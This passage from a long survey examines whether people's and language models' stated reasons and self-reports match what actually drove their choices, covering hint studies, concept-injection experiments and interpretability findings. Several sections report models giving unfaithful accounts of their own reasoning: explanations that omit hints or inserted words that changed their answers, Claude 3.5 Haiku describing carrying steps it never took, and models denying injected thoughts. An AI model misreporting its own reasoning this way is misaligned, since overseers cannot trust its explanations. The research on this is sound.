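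Their other evidence is stronger. They found that a hint could affect the answer partly through a chain of thought that didn't mention the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look for points in favour of option C, and those points might then lead it to choose C. Its reasoning would be one of the causes of its answer, as the apparent fineness of the knit may have been one of the causes of the shopper's choice. Such an explanation would tell a reader something about which considerations the model used, but not whether it deferred to the professor.

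### How much each factor counted

Asking people to report a hidden influence is a hard test because they have no reason to look for it. An easier test is to list the factors openly and ask how much each one counted. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, using choices between homes to rent and between films.

A common model of such choices gives each attribute a weight, *w*, and multiplies it by the option's score on that attribute, *x*:

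> value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose a man choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.6 and traffic a weight of −0.5. One home scores 0.9 for size and 0.8 for traffic, so its value is 0.54 − 0.40 = 0.14. Another scores 0.5 for size and 0.1 for traffic, so its value is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. He chooses the second home, which is smaller but on a quieter street. From enough choices like this, researchers can estimate his weights and compare them with the weights he reports.

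Morris and colleagues recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Participants made 100 choices between options with nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. For the average participant, the correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people who chose homes had relied on a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report. Without the single-attribute participants, the averages in the three studies were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. The average prediction was 0.44 overall and 0.32 among senior faculty.

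People were less accurate at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Some had weighed all of them, while others had used a shortcut, such as looking only at the most important one. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the method that best fitted their choices, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. In terms of Marr's levels, people knew what they were trying to achieve better than they knew the steps they had used. That is roughly what Bakker would expect, although even their reports of the steps were well above chance.

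To test whether participants were just inferring their weights from their own behaviour, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate estimates of the weights. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Observers who were demographically similar to the person did no better. This is good evidence against the idea that people know their reasons only as well as an informed outsider would. Carruthers could still reply that the observers didn't have access to the participants' inner speech, such as "too much traffic", which might explain the difference.

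These findings are compatible with the stocking study. Here the participants had the attributes in front of them and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, whereas nobody in the shop thought of position as a point in favour of a stocking. People may be fairly good at reporting how important the things they considered were, but poor at noticing an influence they would never accept as a reason.

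### The same test on models

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave a closely related test to two language models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 characters, each choosing one kind of thing according to random weights for five attributes. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a condo, and his weight for ceiling height was as likely to favor low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights.

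The researchers then had the models make new choices and used those choices to calculate the weights the models were applying. These were close to the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them to imagine being each character and report the weights. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't guess them from common sense.

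In a second stage, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The table compares the results with those for people. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Morris and colleagues averaged one correlation per person, whereas Plunkett and colleagues calculated a single correlation across all the characters.

| Who reported the weights | Correlation with the weights in use |
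|---|---|
| People choosing homes | 0.80 and 0.86 |
| People choosing films | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, after learning the preferences | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, after training on correct reports | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, after learning the preferences | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini, after training on correct reports | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, without learning the preferences | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini, without learning the preferences | −0.01 |

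Training on correct reports also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into them. When the models chose on behalf of new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. So the models had learned something more general than a list of weights for particular characters.

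The results show that a model's stated reasons can be accurate when it has neither its own choices nor common sense to rely on, but they don't show how the model produces those reasons. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model trained on Macbeth's choices might acquire separate dispositions to choose low ceilings and to say that low ceilings matter. Its report would then be true, but the state behind its choices wouldn't have caused the report. Experiments that directly change a model's internal state are a better way to find out whether that state causes the report.

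Researchers can also infer little about mechanism from a weight, because they calculate it from choices, and very different processes could produce the same choices. Someone who correctly reports that traffic counted heavily has described what her decisions depended on. A pattern theorist could accept her report as true without assuming that anything in her brain stored the weight.

### Changing one factor at a time

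The hint studies use a test that works for both people and models. An experimenter changes one factor, checks whether the decision changes, and checks whether the explanation cites the factor. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model has to say whether Jordan did it to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose the model answers "to be helpful", but changes its answer to "to take credit" when the experimenter adds one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the secrecy, but would leave it out if the added word had made no difference.

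There are four possible results, because the word either changes the decision or doesn't, and the explanation either mentions it or doesn't. Here are some invented numbers for 200 such tests on one model:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word changed the decision | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Word made no difference | 15 | 135 | 150 |

A typical hint study uses only the top row, so it would report that the model acknowledged 60 per cent of the influences. A second model could easily score higher by mentioning nearly everything in the prompt. Suppose it mentioned the word in 40 of the 50 cases where the word mattered, and in 120 of the 150 where it didn't. It would score 80 per cent on the top row, but its explanations wouldn't indicate when the word had mattered, because it mentioned the word at the same rate when it hadn't.

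Cheah and colleagues therefore use the correlation between influence and mention across all four boxes. If *a* and *b* are the numbers in the top row, and *c* and *d* those in the bottom row, it is:

> φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

For the first model, this gives (30 × 135 − 20 × 15) / √(50 × 150 × 45 × 155), or about 0.52. For the second, 40 × 30 and 10 × 120 are equal, so the score is zero.

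The measure has the same problem Ryle's followers had with the woman who takes the umbrella for her sister's sake but would have taken it anyway. If an experimenter cancelled the lunch with her sister, she would still take the umbrella, so the test would score her explanation as inaccurate even though she gave the reason she acted on. The simple version of the test would also miss a factor that made a decision more likely without reversing it.

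*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes some further problems specific to language models. The same prompt can produce different answers, and removing a comma can sometimes change the answer. So if an answer changes after someone inserts a word, the word's meaning may not be the cause. Experimenters can reduce this problem by repeating each test and including a control, such as an irrelevant insertion of the same length.

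### Supplying what was missing

The employer in the earlier example said he had turned down an applicant because she lacked a certificate. We could test his claim by giving her the certificate and having him decide again. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) applied this test to language models, with possible answers to quiz questions as the candidates.

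Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. In its explanation, it ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because that film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence that did, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. An irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't cause this switch. The missing fact had therefore made a difference, but it was a bad reason for ruling out the film, because *The Hole in the Wall* wasn't one of the two films in the question.

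The overall results were less clear. In tests on three models with four options per question, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. Among questions where only one of the two changed the choice, the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But this result didn't hold up in three other models, or in the original three when they had six options. In the six-option tests, the clearest effect was that the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named as rejected than to one it hadn't mentioned. Almost any extra text about a rejected option might make it more attractive. When a model listed a specific fact as missing from a profile, the fact was there about 32 per cent of the time.

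These were small models, and quiz questions are very different from job applications. But anyone who has to check a model's decisions about people could use the method, since it requires only the model's stated reason and a second run.

### Size and training

Larger models do better on at least one kind of test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify a text, such as a film review, and then to make a small edit that would reverse their own verdict. A model that can identify what its verdict depends on should be able to find such an edit. The success rate correlated with model size (0.87) and rose by about 12 percentage points each time the number of parameters doubled.

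This seems to conflict with Young's finding that size matters less than training, but the tasks differ. To reverse its verdict on a film review, a model can change "wonderful" to "dreadful", which would work on almost any reader. Larger models may succeed because they have more information about reviews in general, without having any special information about themselves. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models' edits were also more likely to fall on words people had marked as important, which fits this explanation. They also found that asking a model to identify its reasons before editing made the edits look more sensible to people but less likely to reverse its verdict.

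In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) warns against a similar mistake when models explain what people do. A model could predict someone's choice from general patterns and then give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with how the person chose. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices in much the same way.

The timing of an explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether an explanation of one answer helps to predict the same model's answer to another question about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised prediction accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for explanations written afterwards. Self-knowledge doesn't explain the whole gain, because one model's reasoning also helped to predict other models' answers. Llama's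 reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama and by an average of 18 for the others, so most of what it contained was evidently useful information about the passage.

Developers can also train models to give more faithful explanations. Cheah and colleagues rewarded two small models whenever an explanation mentioned an inserted word that had changed the decision, or left out one that hadn't. The correlation between a word's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a type of question the models hadn't trained on. Explanations improved much less when the researchers replaced the random words with a different kind of influence, such as a user's stated opinion.

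They also tried training models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became good at this but still didn't mention the influence when they explained their decisions. So an unfaithful explanation doesn't show that a model lacks the information. The model may be able to detect an influence and still produce the sort of explanation people usually give, in which random words and other people's opinions rarely appear.

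### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

The best-known mismatch between a model's explanation and its internal computation comes from a 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built an approximation of the model that was easier to interpret, traced how the approximation's features affected one another, and checked the results by altering features in the model itself.

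The researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the size of the total, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the total must be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from texts written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding during training.

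The model's account was partly right, since one path handled the last digits separately. But the researchers found no step in which the model carried a one.

Bakker thinks this is what happens when a system has no information about its own mechanism. The model produced a familiar explanation, and it had no information showing that the explanation left out what had really happened. This describes the model's case well, but it doesn't extend easily to people doing the same sum. A child can be right about the steps she took without knowing anything about her neurons. If she adds on paper and says she carried the one, she usually did, and she can point to the small 1 above the tens.

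On the inner-cause view, the model's statement is false for the same reason as the neighbour's claim that the woman took the umbrella because of the rain. Both give the wrong cause. Sellars's Dick could likewise misreport a thought without showing that people have no thoughts. The case counts against the inner-cause view only if such errors are so common that no stated reason matches an inner state. The studies of decision weights make that unlikely.

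A pattern theorist would look at what else the model does. Someone who adds by carrying will sometimes forget to carry and get 85 for this sum, but is unlikely to get 105. A system that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could make either error, and could also be wrong by ten on a sum that involves no carrying, such as 32 plus 54. If the model made errors that fit only the second method, its behaviour would be evidence that it doesn't carry, whatever explanation it outputs. If its behaviour fitted both methods equally well, a pattern theorist would have trouble explaining what Anthropic's researchers discovered by looking inside the model.

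On the practice view, the model gave a good explanation, because an explanation should justify the answer to the listener. A person who asks how the model got 95 may want to know why she should accept the answer, and she can follow the school method with a pencil to confirm the total. A list of activations wouldn't help her. Mathematicians likewise don't expect a published proof to record how its author first thought of the result. Similarly, Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat models' explanations as arguments to assess, rather than as accounts of how the model reached its conclusion.

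That is a reasonable answer to "How do you know it's 95?", but the researchers had asked how the model got there, and its reply described steps it hadn't taken. The model could have given the same justification accurately by saying "You can check it by carrying the one." Even Herrewijnen and colleagues say that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This hardly matters for a sum, because anyone can check the justification and then doesn't need to know where the answer came from. But the rejected applicant can confirm that she lacks the certificate and still not know whether her accent counted against her.

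## Whether a language model's reports about itself depend on its internal states

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers by describing steps it hadn't taken. Even a correct description wouldn't have shown that it had access to its own processing, because it could have learned how to explain addition from schoolbooks. A report about an inner state can be true by luck, by training, or by inference from behaviour. To find out whether the state produced the report, researchers have to change the state and see whether the report changes with it, which they can do directly in a language model.

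### Four criteria

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model describes its state correctly.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that describes itself as a transformer, the usual type of network for language models, may be right only because its developers trained it to give that answer.
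- Internality: the state influences the description inside the network, and not through text the model has already written. A model that reads back its own strange replies and concludes that someone has tampered with it doesn't meet this criterion.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

Lindsey explains the last criterion with a model whose activations a researcher has altered so that it tends to output "love". If the researcher asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then add "love" only because the alteration made that word likely. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model had no information about its own state until it finished the sentence.

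### Whether a causal link is enough

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They applied this definition to Google's Gemini models. Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and, in describing its creative process, claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It couldn't have done so, and Comșa and Shanahan concluded that it was imitating what human writers say about their work.

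They did accept as introspection a case involving temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. When asked to estimate its temperature, Gemini usually replied that it didn't have one. After they reminded it that it did, it correctly inferred that the setting was low because its replies had been consistent and focused. The temperature had affected the report through the text of those replies. By the same definition, the woman who works out that she expects rain by noticing the umbrella in her hand is introspecting.

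Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, find this too permissive. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly say that she has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but the experimenter could have read the thermometer just as well. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that a system introspects only if it learns about its states in a way that is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which people notice without observing their own behaviour.

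To test whether language models have access to their own internal states, Song and colleagues had four models write sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game) and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a deliberately crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

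This is good evidence that the models were judging style. It is weak evidence about their access to other states, because the software uses the temperature only at the final step, when it picks a word using the network's scores. The network never receives the temperature, so a fairer test would use a state inside the network.

A report based on the kind of cue Bakker describes could meet Comșa and Shanahan's criterion. The neglect view would be harder to defend if reports carried detailed information that no outsider could get as easily.

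### Concept injection

Lindsey's main experiment puts a concept into a model's activations and asks whether the model detects it. He calls the technique concept injection, and it has four steps:

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", records its activations in one layer, and subtracts the average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
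2. In a new conversation, he explains that he can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so in half the trials.
3. He asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. In the injection trials, he adds the bread pattern to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

In symbols, if **a** is the list of activations for "bread", **m** the average for other words, **h** the activations during the new conversation, and α the strength of the injection:

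> **v** = **a** − **m**
>
> **h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Suppose a layer had only three activations. If they are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.1 for "bread", and average 0.8, 0.7 and 1.0 for other words, the pattern **v** is the difference, 1.2, −0.2 and 0.1. At a strength of 2, the researcher adds 2.4, −0.4 and 0.2 to the activations the prompt would otherwise produce. The prompt itself stays the same, so the model can't learn about the injection from it.

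Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials. In one failed trial, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

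The same patterns didn't produce more yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, which suggests that injections don't just make a model more likely to answer yes. Lindsey also tested whether the model might claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When Lindsey invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

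The successes meet the first three criteria, but Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth is only indirect. To answer yes when asked about an injected thought, a model seems to need some information beyond the injected concept, such as bread. The models also described the thoughts as intrusive or unusually vivid, but Lindsey could not check those descriptions.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as though the model had written it, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the word appeared. Participants in the choice-blindness study relied on a photograph in front of them when they defended choices they hadn't made, whereas this model relied on a trace of its own earlier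 processing. Bakker could call that trace a cue, since a researcher can forge it, but it is not outward evidence like the photograph.

These experiments show that a model's report can depend directly on an internal state, but not that the model has any information about mechanism. For example, an answer that correctly identifies a thought about bread contains nothing about layers, activations, or how the concept affects the next word.

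### Why the models guess apples

Lederman and Mahowald, who had also worked on the temperature study, repeated the main experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), using 821 concepts and two of the largest openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected between 4 and 54 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, but correctly named the concept in only 1 to 14 per cent. Neither model gave a false alarm in a total of 80 trials.

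When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept. If the models had partial information about the concept, one would expect them to guess "cake" more often than "apple" when the concept was bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. When the models name the concept correctly, they do so because the injection has made that word a more likely output.

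Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers changed the model's earlier reply from "Ok." to the name of the concept, such as "Bread." For Qwen, this increased correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. In the second, correct naming fell sharply when they stopped the injection before the model began its answer.

Their control questions give more reason for caution. With injections at many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. Even at one of the layers where its reports seemed most specific to itself, in 29 per cent of trials it claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected injections into itself more often than that, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect.

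Lederman and Mahowald compare their result with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something is going on in their minds and then make up what it is. The result also fits the neglect view well. A car's warning light depends on the state of the engine, but a driver who sees only the light has to guess what the fault is.

### The circuits behind the answer

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answers when asked whether it detects an injected concept. Some features in the layers just after the injection, called "evidence carriers", respond to many kinds of disturbance. They suppress later "gate" features that would otherwise make the model answer no. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these all act on a common set of gates. Detecting an injection and naming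 the concept depend on largely separate mechanisms, with those for naming in later layers, which helps explain why a model can do one without the other.

The answers also understated what the network had detected. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse some requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that its network detected nothing.

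Before its developers trained it as an assistant, Gemma couldn't do the task. It reported a thought in 42 per cent of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared when developers trained it to prefer the better of two answers. Macar and colleagues found that training on pairs of answers from each subject area they tried had some effect. In Sellars's story, Dick learns to report his thoughts because Jones applauds his correct reports, but nobody had rewarded OLMo for detecting injections.

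Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave smaller models a task that is easier to score. The model sees ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to output that word's label or "none". They used only its first output, so it couldn't learn about the injection from its own answer.

The researchers found two small groups of attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. "Gate heads" affected whether the model reported a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it reported. When the researchers combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one word with router-head outputs from an injection at another, the model usually named the word that matched the router-head outputs.

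| Model | Task | Success with an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Detect and name the concept | About 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Detect an injection | 4–54% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Detect an injection | 4–32% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | Detect an injection | 11% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with refusals removed (Macar and colleagues) | Detect an injection | 64% | 7% |
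| Gemma 3 12B (Zou and colleagues) | Find the position | 66% | 12% |
| Qwen3 4B (Zou and colleagues) | Find the position | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Zou and colleagues) | Find the position | 44% | 37% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because guessing among the ten positions would succeed 10 per cent of the time, and Zou and colleagues kept only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier tests. But these models clearly have internal mechanisms that connect a disturbance to a report, so their successful reports aren't just imitations of human talk about inner life.

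### Detecting something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect their own states as such. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which one the model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered the activations directly. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, meaning direct changes to their activations, even when the instructions explained the difference.

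Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access wouldn't be enough for introspection in a strong sense. A simple program could output "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. Its reports would be reliable, and the internal state would cause them, but the program wouldn't represent that state as its own. They want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's other representations, and they think behaviour alone can't provide it.

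Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the anomaly is internal, the report depends on it, and the report isn't a direct translation of it into words. The two groups seem to disagree more about what counts as introspection than about what the models do. People might also struggle to tell a thought caused by a surgeon's electrode from one prompted by a suggestive remark, but nobody would conclude from this that they couldn't introspect.

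Bakker would welcome Singh and colleagues' results, because a signal that something is odd is the kind of shallow cue he describes. But he can't adopt their stricter condition as it stands, since it requires one internal state to be about another and he denies that anything in a brain is about anything.

Singh and colleagues raise the simpler objection that a model might predict measurements of its own activations from the prompt alone. In one experiment, the prompt contained a false claim that conflicted with a fact the model had learned, for instance that the capital of France is Rome. Researchers measured how strongly each answer figured in the model's processing, sorted the results into three levels, and had the model predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time for the fact and 54 per cent for the false claim. A simple classifier that received only the two names,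 such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 and 55 per cent of the time. The model may have used its internal states, but its accuracy doesn't show that it did, because the classifier was at least as accurate without access to them.

A model may learn to report an injection's position correctly and still have no access to its ordinary reasoning. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal states at one of nine sentences and trained a simple probe to find which one. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. The probe did better than chance even on untrained networks with random weights, so an injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read.

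### When the question changes the state

Developers sometimes ask models to rate their own states with a number. To check such ratings, Martorell and Bianchi's *Don't Ask* (2026) trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. They asked each model for a rating from 0 to 9 after every reply in 100 conversations. They kept the questions and ratings out of the conversation so that these couldn't affect later replies.

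The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Where ratings and probe readings were clearly positively related, the reading from before the question explained on average 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and the reading from just after it explained 13.6 per cent. The question itself shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the reading after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far, so the shift was not specific to questions about feelings.

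The ratings did depend on the activations. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activations in the direction of a probe, the rating usually changed as they expected. But the rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A happiness rating can therefore meet Lindsey's grounding criterion and still be nearly useless for learning about the model's state before the question. The models were fairly small, although the results didn't improve with size within that range.

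People have a similar problem, since reporting an emotion can change it. Bakker's evidence from patients was about remembered pain, but Martorell and Bianchi's results suggest that some reports about the present may also be misleading, because the question helped create the state they describe.

### What a model is ready to put into words

Injections are artificial, and it would be useful to know which of a model's ordinary states it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that make a model ready to output a particular word, whether or not it ever does. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with a matrix for each layer:

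> *J*ₗ = average of ∂**h**_final / ∂**h**ₗ

Here **h**ₗ is the list of activations in layer *l*, and **h**_final is the list in the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. The fraction measures how much a small change in **h**ₗ would change **h**_final. The researchers average it over many positions in a thousand texts, which removes effects that depend on one particular context. They then multiply the model's current activations by *J*ₗ and use the model's usual final step to convert the result into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are those the activations would tend to produce.

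When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But the lens also picked out representations of "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Only a few such representations were strongly active at a time. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning.

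They compare this with the global workspace theory of the brain, which says that information becomes available for report when a shared system broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts the circuits that adjust posture and breathing with a deliberate plan to go shopping, which a person can describe. Stanislas Dehaene, who helped develop the theory, and Lionel Naccache comment on the research in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They describe several rounds of discussion with Lindsey while the work was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

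This picture, in which only a little of a model's extensive processing is available for report, fits Bakker's view, but another result is harder to reconcile with it. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in conversations that nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the representations that the training had added. If they are right, some of the states that prepare a model to give reasons also guide what it does, as the inner-cause view says beliefs do.

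The lens finds states that tend to make the model output a particular word, as in Lindsey's "love" example, but to report such a state, the model would also need some way to register that it was in it. The lens also works mainly for concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues regard it as only an approximate guide to what the model can report.

### Training models to explain themselves

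If a model can't describe its own computations, researchers can try to teach it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used existing tools to study Llama 3.1 8B, then trained models to predict the results. The models had to describe what a given feature responds to, and to predict how changing an activation would alter the answer and whether removing part of the prompt, such as a hint, would change it.

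The researchers trained a copy of Llama and several other models to explain the original Llama. The table gives their scores, out of 100, for describing features. The last column covers whole sets of activations, which the models hadn't seen in training. Its scores measure how well the description predicted when the network would become active in that way, as a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
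|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a copy of the original | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained as an assistant | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, since the copy did better than an unrelated model of the same size and, on whole activations, a much larger related model. But the earlier version of Llama did as well as the copy, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internal representations rather than from being the same model. The driver who braked in time because she would have made the same decision as the man in front had this kind of advantage. The explainers also received the activations as part of their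 input, which is less like noticing one's own state than like interpreting a scan of one's own brain.

Researchers can also look for a shared cause of a model's choices and reports without training it to report anything. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported the preferences they had learned for fictional characters, but they might have learned to choose and to report separately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*) trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on the choices and tested it at two stages. At the earlier stage, the correlation between its choices and the intended preferences was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. By the later stage, these had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

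They then made 32 pairs of models, one built on each stage, and measured which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. These two sets of components overlapped much more in the models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08. In those models, the same layer was the most important for both tasks. This is the best evidence so far that an accurate report about a preference can share a cause with the choices it describes. But the preferences were simple ones that the researchers had trained into the models, and the reports were about how much price or noise mattered, not how the network weighed them.

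Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report on their own internal computation. Some networks contain many small subnetworks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each word. Such a model could be asked which expert its router had ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". In one model, a random guess would be right only once in 256 tries. Geiping found that models could learn to answer such questions, and others about how uncertain they had been about the next word, without losing their other abilities. He compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection because an observer can check every answer.

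This suggests that a system can learn about some of its own mechanism, which is consistent with Bakker's claim that untrained self-knowledge leaves mechanism out. The models needed a teacher with access to their internal states. Unlike Jones, who could correct Dick's reports only by watching how Dick behaved, Geiping could check a model's answer against what its router had done.
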